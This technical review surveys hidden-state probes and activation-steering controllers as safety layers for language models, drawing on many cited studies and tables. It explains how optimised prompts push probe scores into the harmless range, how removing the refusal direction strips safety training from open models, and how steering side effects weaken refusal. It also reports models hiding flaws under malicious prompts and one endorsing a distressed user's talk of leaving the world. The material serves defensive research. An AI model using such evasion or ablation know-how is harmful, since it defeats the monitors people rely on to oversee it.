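Nikolaou, Mencattini and colleagues (2025) proved in *Language Models are Injective and Hence Invertible* that in a decoder-only transformer, different prompts almost surely produce different hidden states at the last token. This holds even though normalisation and attention can each lose information by mapping different inputs to the same output. Mishra and colleagues used this theorem in their proof about steered states.

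The proof works like the one for steered states, but the weights are the only variables, so for each pair of prompts it is enough to find one set of weights that separates them. If the prompts differ in their last token, the weights can switch off everything except that token's vector. If they differ earlier, one attention head can copy the first differing token to the end. Randomly chosen initial weights therefore almost never produce a collision. Training doesn't change this, because a step of gradient descent can't turn a region of possible weights with positive volume into a set with zero volume.

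Nikolaou and colleagues also looked for collisions directly, comparing about 5 billion pairs from 100,000 prompts, and found none. They counted a pair as a collision only if the distance was below 0.000001. In Llama-3.1-8B, the closest pair was 0.001 apart at the first layer and 0.62 apart at the last. Rounding can cause collisions if it is coarse enough. *Transformer Injectivity & Geometric Robustness* (2025) reports none when activations were rounded to 8 bits, but a modest number at 4 bits, mostly in deeper layers.

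The theorem partly addresses the worry about treating one token's vector as the full state. Two different conversations with an unsteered model almost surely end in different vectors, though the vectors can be very similar.

Nikolaou and colleagues recovered prompts from hidden states with the same kind of token-by-token search that Mishra and colleagues tried on steered states. On 100 prompts of 20 tokens each in GPT-2 Small, the search recovered every token and took 28 seconds per prompt on average. But it needs the hidden states at all positions, and how to recover a prompt efficiently from the last state alone is still an open question. *Language Model Memory and Memory Models for Language* (2026) accordingly distinguishes between being invertible on real inputs, as language models are, and having an inverse that someone can find in practice.

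### Why a probe can fail when no information is missing

Nikolaou and colleagues conclude that when a probe fails, the reason is not that the information is missing. This is correct for information about the prompt, but it is a very weak assurance, because their theorem also holds for an untrained network with random weights. That network's hidden states identify the prompt perfectly, yet nobody would expect a probe to find harmfulness in them.

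Because a probe is a simple function, it can detect danger only if dangerous states lie together. A whole number's value determines whether it is odd or even, for example, but no threshold separates the odd numbers from the even ones. Injectivity guarantees that different inputs produce different states, but not that harmful requests end up on one side of a simple boundary or stay there when someone rewords them.

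Two states that differ by 0.001 are distinct under the theorem, but a probe may give them practically the same score. Even perfect knowledge of the prompt doesn't determine the answer, because the model samples its tokens at random and may refuse on one run and comply on the next. Whether probes work therefore has to be tested empirically.

### Probe scores on plain and disguised requests

Probes do well on ordinary benchmarks. *Safety Beyond the Interface* (Khatri, Prabhu and Neogi, 2026) trained a small neural network on the last token's final-layer state in LLaMA-3.1-8B. The probe's F1 scores were 99.1% on WildJailbreak, 82.7% on BeaverTails and 83.5% on AEGIS 2.0, three collections of harmful and harmless examples. F1 combines precision (the share of alarms that are correct) with recall (the share of harmful cases that raise an alarm). On AEGIS 2.0, the probe beat several separate guard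 models with 7 or 8 billion parameters, though it has only 12.6 million and runs in under a millisecond.

Khatri and colleagues obtained the 99.1% using only the plain prompts in WildJailbreak, which also contains adversarial ones. They wanted to classify intent and left adversarial robustness to future work. They also describe the safety information as linearly separable, but their scores don't establish this because their six-layer network isn't linear. Linearity matters for control because a linear probe gives a single direction in which to push the hidden state, which a nonlinear probe generally doesn't.

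*Before the Last Token* (Doda, 2026) tested how well probes detect harmful requests when they are disguised. The probes read the hidden state at the last token of the prompt and were trained only on plain harmful and harmless prompts. Doda then tested them on new harmful requests, on the same requests embedded in text meant to bypass a model's safety training, and on harmless questions that sound dangerous. The table also includes a method that reads the whole prompt.

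| Model | Plain harmful requests flagged, last token | Disguised requests flagged, last token | Harmless questions flagged, last token | Disguised requests flagged, whole prompt | Harmless questions flagged, whole prompt |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 95.0% | 72.2% | 23.0% | 98.1% | 9.5% |
| Mistral-7B | 94.6% | 86.9% | 32.5% | 97.0% | 15.0% |
| OLMo3-7B | 95.0% | 63.6% | 36.0% | 97.0% | 6.0% |

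Lowering the alarm threshold would have caught more of the disguised requests, but it would also have added to the false alarms on harmless questions. Making the probe larger hardly helped. Its first step reduces the hidden state to 64 numbers, and when Doda raised this to 1,024, recall on disguised requests rose from 72.2% to 78.0% for Llama but fell from 63.6% to 55.7% for OLMo3.

The explanation seems to be that the probe's first step acts much like the matrix C in the rank test. The probe can respond only to the part of the hidden state that survives this step. Doda found that only 2.4% to 3.5% of the squared length of the average difference between the missed requests and harmless prompts lay in that part. A random direction in a hidden state of 4,096 numbers would have about 1.6% there. So the missed requests differed from harmless ones, but almost entirely in directions these probes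 don't detect.

The danger was also visible earlier in the prompt. Where Doda could locate the original harmful request inside a missed prompt, the same probe always raised an alarm at the request's own tokens, but the score had dropped by the last token. Taking the highest score anywhere in the prompt doesn't work, because it flagged all of the disguised requests and all of the harmless questions. Comparing two statistical models did work. One model describes how hidden states change from token to token in harmful prompts, the other describes how they change in harmless ones, and the method checks which fits better. This resembles working out the trolley's speed from successive positions. Doda presents the method as a diagnostic tool, and nobody has yet tested it against an attacker who knows about it.

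An attacker who can optimise prompts against a good probe can make it useless. In *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?*, Alotaibi and Ahmed (2026) tested a linear probe on a middle layer. Its AUROC, the chance that a random harmful prompt scores higher than a random harmless one, was 0.933, where 0.5 is guessing. The probe blocked 89 of 100 plain harmful prompts but 0 of 300 under such an attack, which moved the scores into the range of harmless prompts. A second probe, at an early layer, separated two harmless collections of text better than it separated harmful from harmless text, which suggests that it mostly detected topics. The models were old, chiefly Vicuna-7B from 2023, and newer models may represent harm more robustly, but a high AUROC on plain prompts evidently doesn't guarantee any minimum performance under attack.

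Even without an attacker, most alarms can be false when harmful requests are rare. Alotaibi and Ahmed set their threshold so that the probe blocked 1% of general instructions. If one request in 1,000 is harmful, the probe would then raise 89 correct alarms and 999 false ones in 100,000 requests. False alarms matter less for a controller that makes small changes than for a filter that refuses requests, provided that the changes do little damage to harmless answers.

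Bhandari and Lingthep (2026), in *Do Benign-Trained Hidden-State Probes Detect Tool Errors Under Adversarial Conditions?*, compared how well probes and much simpler signals detect wrong calls to software tools by models acting as agents. Such calls are not necessarily harmful. The simple signals measured the model's uncertainty, for example how widely it spread its probabilities over possible next tokens. The probes were trained on ordinary runs and also tested under three kinds of attack. In the worst case, Qwen2.5-14B with adversarial system instructions, the probe had an AUROC of 0.431, against 0.758 for the spread of next-token probabilities. The probe did worse than guessing because it tended to rate correct calls as riskier than wrong ones.

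That was the most extreme result. Only 6 of 72 comparisons were statistically significant after correction for multiple testing, and all 6 came from that model and condition. The probes weren't strong on ordinary runs either, with AUROCs between 0.62 and 0.70. The comparison also slightly favours the uncertainty scores, because the probe read the state just before the tool call, while the token-based scores used the call itself.

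### Reading the danger in time

Many probes take a single reading, after the model has processed the prompt and before it produces a word. This gives a controller the most time to act, but the probe has to predict whether the answer will be harmful. The harm usually comes later. *Kelp* (2025), a system that monitors answers as they stream, used a language model to mark the first harmful word in each harmful answer, and that word was among the first ten in only 1.25% of samples.

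*Closing the Activation-Cone Blind Spot* (Mitra, 2026) compared five defences on seven models and reported that readings taken only at prompt time miss harm that arises in the response. In November 2026 Mitra added a notice that errors in the evaluation code leave these results unsupported, but a theoretical argument remains. If a defence decides whether to act by checking how close the hidden state at one layer is to a reference set of harmless states, it can't stop an attack whose states lie inside that set, even if it checks again at every token. This is true almost by definition, since the check can't distinguish those states from harmless ones. Alotaibi and Ahmed's result of 0 out of 300 shows that attackers can sometimes find such states.

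*Beyond Attack Success Rate* (Park, Park and colleagues, 2026) provides better evidence for reading the hidden state during the answer. It tracks the difference between the model's scores for words typical of compliance and its scores for words typical of refusal, which the model computes from its final hidden state. Across 720 adversarial conversations with four models, the average difference over the first five tokens predicted attack success with an AUROC of 0.77. A rule that stopped suspicious answers early reduced the attack success rate from 39.6% to 13.1%, without false alarms on plain harmless questions. But the rule had no effect on attacks spread over several turns of conversation. For one model, these succeeded 40% of the time with and without the rule.

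*Defending Large Language Models Against Jailbreak Attacks via In-Decoding Safety-Awareness Probing* (2026) describes a safety check that runs at a random 20% of the steps while the model writes. It worked substantially better than the same check on the finished text, and best at the moment when the harmful content appeared, which is already rather late for a controller. *AERIC* (2026) aims to raise the alarm earlier by comparing the path of the hidden states with the path that safe answers to similar prompts take. It added only 2.34% to the average response time of Qwen3-8B, but its tests allowed false alarms on 10% of safe cases, which would be a lot for a public service.

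One obstacle to better timing is the training data. Most datasets label a whole answer as harmful or harmless and don't mark where the harm begins. *TRACE* (2026) gets around this by giving each token a small risk q and combining the risks:

R(t) = 1 − (1 − q(1))(1 − q(2))...(1 − q(t))

The detector learns to make the final R match the label of the whole answer, and the software can stop the answer when R crosses a threshold. R can never fall, so small risks accumulate. If q were 0.001 at every token, R would pass 50% after 693 tokens, even if no single token looked suspicious. Training should keep q well below that on long harmless answers, but as *TRACE* acknowledges, the point where R crosses the threshold doesn't show where the harm begins. That may be good enough for a filter that only has to stop the answer. A controller also has to decide when to start and stop pushing, and a score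 that never falls can't show whether a push has worked.

Once a controller starts steering the model, the probe also has to score hidden states unlike those it was trained on. Its training examples normally come from an unsteered model, and Mishra and colleagues found that steering moves hidden states well away from any that prompts naturally produce.

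## Adding a fixed direction, and its side effects

The simplest controller is open-loop and adds the same vector to the hidden state at every token. Finding the vector often takes only a few hundred examples and very little computation, so most work on activation steering starts with this method.

### From examples to a steering vector

To strengthen refusal, an operator runs the model on a set of harmful requests and a set of harmless ones, and records the hidden state at the last token of each prompt, at one chosen layer. Subtracting one average from the other gives the vector:

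r = mean(h for harmful requests) − mean(h for harmless requests)

This is difference-of-means steering. *Analysing the Safety Pitfalls of Steering Vectors* (Li, Fastowski and colleagues, 2026) takes the refusal version from Arditi and colleagues (2024). A model with safety training refuses most of the first set and answers the second, so the vector should point from answering towards refusing. The vector also picks up any other difference between the two sets, such as topic or length.

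For other traits, researchers often use matched pairs to reduce this problem. In contrastive activation addition, the model processes each multiple-choice question twice, once followed by the letter of the answer that shows the trait and once by the other letter. The vector is the difference between the hidden states at the two letters, averaged across questions.

The operator then tries the vector at various layers and strengths on separate examples and keeps the best combination. While the model runs, the controller computes

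h' = h + m·v

where m is the strength. To suppress a trait, the operator can make m negative or remove the direction altogether. If r has been scaled to length 1, removal (directional ablation) is

h' = h − (h·r)r

where h·r, the projection, measures how far h extends along r.

Suppose hidden states had only two numbers. Two harmful requests give (4, 1) and (6, 3), which average (5, 2), and two harmless ones give (1, 0) and (3, −4), which average (2, −2). The difference is (3, 4), which has length 5, so r is (0.6, 0.8). A new request with h = (2, 1) has a projection of 0.6 × 2 + 0.8 × 1 = 2. Adding half of (3, 4) to h gives (3.5, 3), with a projection of 4.5. Removing the direction from h instead gives (0.8, −0.6), with a projection of 0. Addition raises every state's projection by 2.5, whatever its starting value, while removal sets every projection to 0.

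A safety layer would normally add the refusal direction or remove a harmful one. Removing the refusal direction has the opposite effect. *Refusal geometry reflects refusal training* (2026) describes this as a common way to bypass the safety training of open models, whose users can edit the hidden states themselves.

*Always Refuse* (Borah, Chebrolu and Jaidka, 2026) gives a simple example of the defensive use. The researchers averaged hidden states over about 3,900 safe and 3,900 unsafe prompts, picked layer 20 of Llama 3.1 8B because the two groups were furthest apart there, and added the resulting vector during the first steps of each answer. On 2,210 adversarial prompts, 210 of them harmless, the share of harmful answers fell from 51.9% to 31.3%, which is still nearly a third. A system prompt telling the model to act responsibly reduced it only to 47.3%. With the vector, refusals of the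 harmless prompts rose only from 5.2% to 7.1%, or about four more prompts.

Borah and colleagues print their formula the other way round, as safe minus unsafe. Adding that vector should make the model process a harmful request as harmless and so weaken refusal, which suggests that they actually used the opposite sign.

A safe-minus-unsafe vector makes sense if the aim is harmless content instead of refusal. In *A Simple Yet Effective Method for Non-Refusing Context Relevant Fine-grained Safety Steering* (2025), Ghosh, Bhattacharjee and colleagues built one for each category of harm. On Llama-3-8B, unsafe answers in three categories fell from 80–92.5% to zero, but coherence also fell, from 2.5–3.0 to 1.4–2.0 on a scale that typically runs from 0 to 4. The choice of examples can matter as much as the formula. When they used ordinary instructions as the safe examples, instead of harmless questions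 written to match the harmful ones, unsafe answers still fell to zero, but coherence dropped by at most 0.5 and rose in one category.

### Deciding when to push

Pushing every conversation towards refusal affects many people who have asked for nothing harmful. Conditional steering adds a switch:

h' = h + α·λ·r

Here λ is the strength, and α is 1 if a check on the hidden state indicates danger and 0 otherwise. *Programming Refusal with Conditional Activation Steering* (2024) introduced conditional activation steering (CAST), in which the check measures the cosine similarity between the hidden state and a second vector that represents the kind of prompt to refuse. Cosine similarity is 1 if two vectors point the same way and 0 if they are at right angles.

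CAST makes this comparison only once, while the model reads the prompt, so it can't respond to harm that first appears in the answer. It is also very sensitive to the choice of layer to check, the threshold, and which side of the threshold triggers refusal. *PatchBench* (2026), a benchmark for the side effects of such interventions, configures CAST by searching thresholds from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.001.

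In *Detecting What Queries Seek*, Luo, Wei and Zhao (2026) compared conditional and unconditional methods, including their own, FGAS. FGAS's check uses the MLP output, averaged over all the tokens of the prompt, instead of the full hidden state. In the table, the first figure is the percentage of disguised harmful requests that the model handled safely, averaged over five kinds of attack. The second is a usefulness score out of 100 that combines results on general instructions, knowledge questions, mathematics and harmless questions that sound dangerous.

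| Method | When it pushes | Phi4-mini | Gemma3-4B | Qwen3-8B |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| No steering | Never | 66.4 / 83.3 | 44.0 / 82.9 | 44.0 / 89.0 |
| Jailbreak Antidote | Always | 85.0 / 69.9 | 89.6 / 47.1 | 91.2 / 43.1 |
| Surgical | Always | 86.4 / 66.1 | 75.0 / 77.4 | 62.0 / 84.1 |
| CAST | After a check | 97.6 / 74.8 | 98.6 / 60.8 | 92.2 / 85.0 |
| SCANS | After a check | 67.6 / 75.0 | 80.6 / 76.6 | 59.6 / 74.7 |
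| FGAS | After a check | 97.8 / 81.2 | 97.4 / 81.2 | 98.0 / 87.4 |

An accurate check allows a strong push because harmless requests don't receive it. With FGAS, Luo and colleagues could raise λ from 0 to 3 on Qwen3-8B with almost no effect on ordinary tasks. A poor check can flag harmless requests or miss harmful ones. CAST cut Gemma's accuracy on school mathematics from 84.7% to 24.7%, presumably because its check flagged ordinary problems as harmful, and SCANS apparently missed most of the attacks on Phi4-mini.

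But these were general-purpose attacks, not optimised against the check in FGAS. Alotaibi and Ahmed's probe missed every optimised attack, so a conditional controller that relied on a probe like theirs would not have steered the model during any of them.

### Matching the push to the state

Herbster, Zborowski and colleagues (2026), in *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence*, make the decision separately for each token and also vary the size of the push. They train a linear classifier to separate hidden states from honest and dishonest answers, or from compassionate and dismissive ones. The classifier supplies a direction r of length 1 and a boundary b. For each token, the controller computes the projection ρ = h·r. If ρ is above b, it leaves the token alone. Otherwise it applies one of two rules:

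Target: h' = h + (s − ρ)r

Mirror: h' = h + 2α(b − ρ)r

The target rule moves the token to a preset projection s on the good side. The mirror rule with α = 1 moves the token as far past the boundary b as it was short of b, so a token just on the wrong side hardly moves. Suppose b is 3 and s is 5. The target rule moves a token at 2 to 5, the mirror rule moves it to 4, and a fixed push of 2.5 moves it to 4.5. The target and mirror rules leave a token at 4 where it is, but the fixed push moves it to 6.5.

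In the tests, a malicious system prompt told the model to conceal a specific failure, such as missing a security hole in a code review, or to dismiss users in distress. Another language model scored the answers from 0 to 100. These are Llama-3.3-70B's scores and its accuracy on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, under each kind of steering.

| Condition | Honesty / coherence | MMLU, honesty steering | Compassion / coherence | MMLU, compassion steering |
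| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Normal prompt, no steering | 93 / 95 | 82.2% | 81 / 94 | 82.2% |
| Malicious prompt, no steering | 24 / 94 | – | 25 / 88 | – |
| Malicious prompt, fixed push | 75 / 89 | about 69% | 78 / 87 | about 75% |
| Malicious prompt, target rule | 77 / 87 | 65.8% | 75 / 91 | 78.3% |
| Malicious prompt, mirror rule | 62 / 89 | 78.9% | 71 / 95 | 82.1% |

The mirror rule did the least damage but also restored the least honesty and compassion. The differences in coherence are small, partly because Herbster and colleagues picked settings that kept coherence at 90% or more of its normal level. On Qwen3.6-27B, coherence was between 92 and 95 for every method, and the fixed push restored the most honesty, scoring 80 against 66 for the target rule and 54 for the mirror rule. The stronger argument for the new rules is that they usually harm general ability less and work across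 a wider range of settings. The target rule's poor MMLU result under honesty steering is an exception, which occurred because ordinary text on Llama often fell below the honesty boundary and the controller pushed it unnecessarily.

The mirror rule also worked better in long conversations. Over ten turns of compassion steering, the share of repeated four-word sequences within an answer rose from about 4% to 18% under the fixed push but stayed stable under the mirror rule.

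All the scores in the table come from steering both the prompt's tokens and the answer's. When Herbster and colleagues steered only the answer, Llama's honesty score was just 38 with the fixed push and 42 with either rule. This fits the earlier point that unsteered tokens in the cache keep influencing the answer.

The honesty vector also helped a model that had become broadly misaligned after fine-tuning on risky financial advice. With the target rule, the model's score on a separate honesty benchmark rose from 46.2% to 79.4%, above the 56.3% it had scored before the fine-tuning. Misaligned answers fell from 40.7% to 24.2%, but the model had given none before the fine-tuning.

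### How often a fixed vector works

The averages above don't show how much the effect varies between inputs. Tan, Chanin and colleagues (2024), in *Analysing the Generalisation and Reliability of Steering Vectors*, tested vectors for 40 behaviours on multiple-choice questions. They applied each vector at seven strengths from −1.5 to 1.5 and measured the gap between the model's scores for the two possible answers. For each input, they then fitted a line to the gap against the strength. The slope is positive when the vector works as intended and negative when it has the opposite effect. For several behaviours, almost half of the inputs had negative slopes.

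Some of this variation came from how the answers were labelled rather than from the behaviour itself. A vector could work much better when the intended answer was "A" rather than "B", or "Yes" rather than "No", even though Tan and colleagues had balanced these options in the examples. Behaviours that were easy to steer in Llama-2-7B also tended to be easy to steer in Qwen-1.5-14B, so the difficulty seems to depend mostly on the behaviour and the examples, and less on the model. Vectors usually still worked when the system or user prompt changed, though less well on average. They carried over best when the unsteered model behaved similarly under both prompts. This is a drawback for a safety layer, which is mainly meant to help when a prompt has made the model behave unusually.

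*Understanding (Un)Reliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2025) found the same problem with vectors built from several types of prompt. All of them moved the average in the intended direction, but 29% to 43% of inputs moved the other way. The study also found that a vector, which is an average of many differences between hidden states, works better when those differences point in similar directions. An operator can check this before using the vector.

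Both studies measured scores for single answer tokens, which may matter little in a long text. Cai, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *RealControlBench*, tested steering on more realistic tasks with three models of 8 or 9 billion parameters. They compared difference-of-means steering and several related methods with an unsteered model and with simply asking for the behaviour in the prompt. The benchmark has five parts:

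- **Instruction following.** Steering has to produce a property that a program can check, such as an answer all in lowercase, when the prompt doesn't ask for it.
- **Tool use.** The model has to decide whether to call a tool, ask for missing information or decline, and then carry the task through.
- **Reasoning.** Steering has to improve accuracy on mathematics problems, including problems from competitions that played no part in building the vector.
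- **Shorter reasoning.** The model has to use fewer tokens and still reach the right answer.
- **Safety awareness.** The model has to judge whether the next command of an agent operating a computer is safe, given what the agent has done so far.

No steering method was consistently best. In instruction following, prompting succeeded in 90% to 96% of cases, while the best steering method for each model succeeded in 28% to 39%. Every steering method failed every time to make an answer end with a particular sentence, though prompting did this easily. This may be because there is no obvious way to use a vector that pushes equally at every token to specify something that should happen once, at the end.

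Steering did slightly better than prompting in conversations with several rounds of tool use, but success rates were low. Qwen3-8B completed 10.5% of the tasks with the best steering method, 9.5% with prompting and 8.3% with neither. Steering could also achieve its stated goal but make the model worse at the task. One steering method shortened Llama-3.1-8B's reasoning by 22.8% but reduced its accuracy from 50.6% to 33.8%, while prompting shortened the reasoning by 29.6% and reduced accuracy only to 47.2%.

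In the safety results, the best method raised Qwen's accuracy from 37.2% to 48.3%, slightly above the 46.9% that prompting achieved. All three scores are below the 50% expected from random guessing, since the model was choosing between two labels.

Borah and colleagues found that steering beat prompting at making a model refuse harmful requests, which *RealControlBench* doesn't test. A user's messages may also override an instruction in the prompt more easily than they override a change to the model's activations. Even so, a fixed vector is usually worse than a prompt for behaviour that a prompt can specify and that nobody is trying to subvert.

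### Side effects on refusal

A steering vector that produces its intended effect can still make the model less safe. In *The Rogue Scalpel*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2025) added vectors in random directions while models responded to 100 harmful requests. Compliance rose from zero without steering to between 2% and 27%, depending on the model and the kind of request. It averaged 17% for Llama3-8B and 10% for Qwen2.5-7B.

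They then tried directions with a known meaning, taken from a sparse autoencoder, a second network that breaks hidden states down into features. Of 1,000 features tested in Llama 3.1 8B, 668 led to harmful answers to at least five of the 100 requests. The worst, which represented "brand identity", led to harmful answers to 49. A feature that led to a harmful answer on one request often didn't on another, so an operator can't establish that a vector is safe by testing it on a handful of prompts.

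These pushes were very strong (in the random tests on Llama3-8B, the added vector was twice as long as the average hidden state), so a gentler controller may do much less damage. Korznikov and colleagues do not establish the mechanism, but the geometry suggests part of an explanation. In a space of 4,096 dimensions, a random vector is almost exactly at right angles to the original state, so adding one twice as long makes the total about √(1² + 2²) = 2.24 times as long as the original. The next layer's Norm step scales this back down, so the original contents, including whatever marks the request as harmful, reach attention and the MLP at about 45% of their usual strength. The resulting states also match no prompt, so safety training never covered them.

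Li and colleagues studied the more ordinary case of steering for a trait that has no obvious connection with refusal. They built vectors for traits such as openness, sycophancy and self-awareness in six models with 3 to 32 billion parameters. Steering typically changed the attack success rate on plain harmful requests by less than 15 percentage points. When simple attack wording was added to the requests, steering often raised the rate by more than 30 points, and once by 57, though some vectors lowered it by as much as 50.

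A trait's name did not reliably predict the effect of steering for it. Steering for hostility to LGBTQ rights, for example, made models safer by this measure, though it also made them refuse more harmless requests. The angle between the vector and the refusal direction predicted the effect much better. For the five larger models, under one of the attacks, the correlation between this alignment and the effect on attack success was between −0.92 and −0.95. Vectors strengthened refusal when they pointed along the refusal direction and weakened it when they pointed the opposite way. The smallest model showed no clear relationship.

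If overlap were the whole explanation, removing it should cure the problem. Li and colleagues subtracted from each vector its component along the refusal direction:

v' = v − (v·r)r

With r = (0.6, 0.8) as before, take a vector v = (1, −1) for some unrelated trait. Its dot product with r is −0.2, so adding it five times over lowers the refusal projection by 1. Removing its component along r gives (1.12, −0.84), which leaves the projection unchanged when added. In the real models, this correction reduced the average change in attack success by only 11% to 25%. The correlation is convincing, but most of the effect must come from something other than the vector's overlap with r. Li and colleagues suggest that refusal may depend on several directions, and that later layers may recreate the component that the correction removed.

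Goyal and Daumé (2026), in *Steering Safely or Off a Cliff?*, show how an operator could overlook such damage. They steered four models to stop refusing harmless questions that sound dangerous, as an operator might want to do if a product refuses too much. They tried five methods and included examples of justified refusal so that the models would keep refusing harmful requests. Most methods succeeded, with little or no loss of fluency, knowledge or mathematical ability.

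The methods hardly changed safety on plain harmful requests. Llama-3.1-8B started with a safety score of 0.97 out of 1, and the methods changed it by −0.10 to +0.01. When the same kind of request was disguised with text designed to get around safety training, the score started at 0.55 and fell by 0.19 to 0.30. The other three models also became less safe on disguised requests under every method, with scores falling by 0.05 to 0.18. One method made its vector perpendicular to a direction for justified refusal, much like Li and colleagues' correction. It lowered Llama-3.1-8B's safety score by 0.03 on plain requests and 0.25 on disguised ones.

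Goyal and Daumé attribute this to disguised harmful requests producing hidden states close to those of harmless ones. Adding a direction that makes the model more likely to answer harmless questions therefore also makes it more likely to answer disguised harmful ones. A standard safety test would have missed this, because its harmful requests produce hidden states elsewhere in the space.

### Why one vector does so many things

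Backfiring vectors and lost refusals have much the same cause. Let F(h) be the model's tendency, from state h, to behave as the operator wants. A small push m·v changes this by approximately

m(∇F(h)·v)

where ∇F(h) is the direction in which F rises fastest at h. If F were linear, ∇F would be the same everywhere and the vector would work equally well on every input. In a transformer, ∇F varies with the state. Take F = x1·x2 and v = (1, 0). The change is then m·x2, so the push helps when x2 is positive and backfires when it is negative. If x2 is positive for two thirds of inputs and similar in size for all of them, the average improves and a third of the inputs get worse.

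Refusal is another function, G(h), of the same hidden state, and the push changes it by about m(∇G(h)·v). This change is zero only if v is at right angles to ∇G(h), which varies from state to state. Removing v's component along one average refusal direction therefore can't protect refusal in every state. A designer could protect more directions, but many behaviours are worth preserving, and each restriction leaves less of the original push.

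An open-loop controller cannot correct either problem because it never measures the effect of its push. The same push can have the intended effect on some inputs and the opposite effect on others. The conditional methods measure the state, but only to decide whether to push or how hard. Detecting that a push has backfired on a particular input requires a second measurement after the push, and correcting it requires a controller that uses that measurement to choose the next push.

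## Controllers that measure the hidden state and correct it

With feedback, if a push at layer 20 is too weak, or layer 20's own computation partly undoes it, the controller can detect this at layer 21 and push again. Existing designs differ in how much information about the model they use. LiSeCo needs only a probe at each layer. PID steering also uses the average effect of earlier pushes on a set of example prompts. Activation-LQR uses an approximate model of every layer to plan ahead.

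### The smallest correction that satisfies a probe

For LiSeCo, Cheng and Amo Alonso train a linear probe at each layer. The probe has a weight vector w, and w·x estimates some property of the text, such as its toxicity, from the hidden state x. If the score may not exceed a limit c, the controller needs the shortest vector u for which

w·(x + u) ≤ c

Any u consists of a part along w and a part at right angles to w. The part at right angles makes u longer without changing the score, so the shortest u doesn't have one. That leaves u = a·w for some number a. The shortest push also stops exactly at the limit, so w·x + a‖w‖² = c, where ‖w‖ is the length of w. Solving for a gives

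u = ((c − w·x) / ‖w‖²) w

when the score is above c. Otherwise u is zero.

If w = (3, 4), the limit is 5 and the state is (3, 1), then the score is 13, which is 8 over the limit. Since ‖w‖² is 25, the controller subtracts 8/25 of w, or (0.96, 1.28), from the state. The new state is (2.04, −0.28), which has a score of 5. This correction has a length of 1.6, while a state with a score of 6 would need a correction of only 0.2.

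A lower limit works the same way, so the operator can set a range. In practice, a logistic function turns w·x into a probability, and the controller converts the operator's probability limits into limits on w·x. A maximum probability of 0.005, the setting in the main comparisons, means that w·x must stay below ln(0.005/0.995), or about −5.3.

LiSeCo chooses the push at each layer separately. Choosing them all together would be better, because each push changes what the next layer receives, but the layers are too nonlinear for a simple formula to do this. The separate pushes may add up to more than necessary, but LiSeCo still guarantees that the probe's score at each layer is inside the band after the correction.

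Cheng and Amo Alonso tested LiSeCo on three models with 2 to 8 billion parameters. The probes were about 90% accurate for toxicity in the middle layers and a little over 80% for negative sentiment. Each model continued the first ten words of a comment or review, and half of these openings had previously led it to write something toxic or negative. The probe scores stayed inside the requested band for every model and task. LiSeCo reduced toxicity and negativity about as well as the other steering methods tested, and its text was more natural.

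The text followed the limits less closely than the activations did. A lower limit consistently led to fewer toxic or negative continuations, but even the most extreme limits didn't eliminate them. For the guarantee to extend to text, the probe would have to give the text's true score at every hidden state the model can reach. Cheng and Amo Alonso say this rarely holds in practice. Steering makes it even less likely, because the probe was trained on an unsteered model and steering produces states that no prompt produces.

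They also tested unfamiliar text by making models continue English text in Spanish, a task that is easy to score. On familiar kinds of text, a language classifier gave Gemma-2-2B's continuations an average probability of 91% of being Spanish. This fell to 61% for proceedings of the European Parliament and 29% for computer code. Llama-3-8B and Mistral-7B scored much higher on code, at 89% and 93%. Gemma often wrote French or Portuguese instead. The probes were trained only on English and Spanish sentences, so they may have measured something closer to "not English", which also describes French and Portuguese.

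LiSeCo was also less effective when the prompt already had the unwanted property, so Cheng and Amo Alonso recommend using it to prevent that property rather than to correct it. But LiSeCo acts only after the state has crossed the limit, whereas a barrier method also restricts how fast the state may approach the limit.

### Keeping the model in its usual role

*The Assistant Axis* (Lu, Gallagher and colleagues, 2026) uses a one-sided version of this correction, called activation capping. The paper, based on work partly done at Anthropic, studies the helpful assistant character that a chatbot normally presents. Some attacks tell the model to play a different character, one willing to answer a harmful request. A model can also drift out of its usual role in long conversations, especially when the user is emotionally vulnerable or the conversation is about the model's own nature.

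To measure this, Lu and colleagues had three models answer questions in 275 roles, such as consultant, jester and ghost. They averaged the hidden states for the role-playing answers and subtracted the result from the average for ordinary answers. This gives the "assistant axis". If v is the axis scaled to length 1 and τ is the lowest permitted projection, the controller computes

h' = h + max(τ − h·v, 0) v

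With v = (0.6, 0.8), τ = 3 and h = (2, 1), the projection of h onto v is 2. The controller adds v once, giving (2.6, 1.8), which has a projection of 3. It does not change states with a projection above 3, so the "cap" is actually a minimum. The formula is the same as LiSeCo's with only a lower limit, but the direction comes from a difference of averages instead of a trained classifier.

Lu and colleagues set the floor at the 25th percentile of the recorded projections, which is roughly where the average ordinary answer lies. The controller therefore probably makes small changes to many ordinary answers too. Correcting a single layer had little useful effect, so they applied the floor at 8 of the 64 layers in Qwen 3 32B and 16 of the 80 in Llama 3.3 70B. On 1,100 attacks that rely on role-play, harmful answers fell by nearly 60%, with no overall loss on tests of instruction following, knowledge,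 mathematics and emotional intelligence. These results may be slightly optimistic, since the team chose the floor and the layers by comparing results on the same tests.

They also replayed some troubling conversations with the floor in place. In one, a simulated user in distress had become attached to Llama 3.3 70B and talked about leaving the world behind. The model had endorsed this when unsteered, but with the floor it treated the same messages as signs of serious distress and suggested contact with other people.

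But distance from the assistant role is only a moderate predictor of harm. Lu and colleagues used role-playing prompts to move Qwen 3 32B to various points along the axis, then asked harmful questions. The correlation between the projection and the rate of harmful answers was between 0.39 and 0.52, so the projection accounted for roughly 15% to 27% of the variation. The angel and demon roles were about equally far from the assistant, yet the demon gave more harmful answers. Harmful answers were very rare at the assistant end, but technical questions and requests for practical instructions tend to keep a model there, so an attack that disguises a harmful request as one of these might never trigger the controller.

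The right floor also depends on the language. Yoo, Rozen and Harris (2026), in *The Assistant Persona Differs Across Languages in Activation Space*, repeated the measurements on Qwen3-32B in 31 languages. The cosine similarity between the English axis and the others ranged from 0.38 for Swahili to 0.91 for Spanish, while two measurements in English had a similarity of 0.97. In all 30 other languages, the model's average state for ordinary answers was below the English floor. A cap set in English would therefore shift the model's state during ordinary answers in all of them. The shift would generally be largest in the languages with the least text on the web.

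The direction transferred across languages better than the floor did. In a role-play attack across nine languages, adding a vector towards the assistant end reduced the share of clearly harmful answers from 51.1% to 22.9%. At high strengths, Yoo and colleagues found no significant difference between using the English axis and using each language's own axis. An operator could therefore probably get much of the benefit by recalibrating the floor for each language, although Yoo and colleagues didn't test this.

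### Proportional, integral and derivative control

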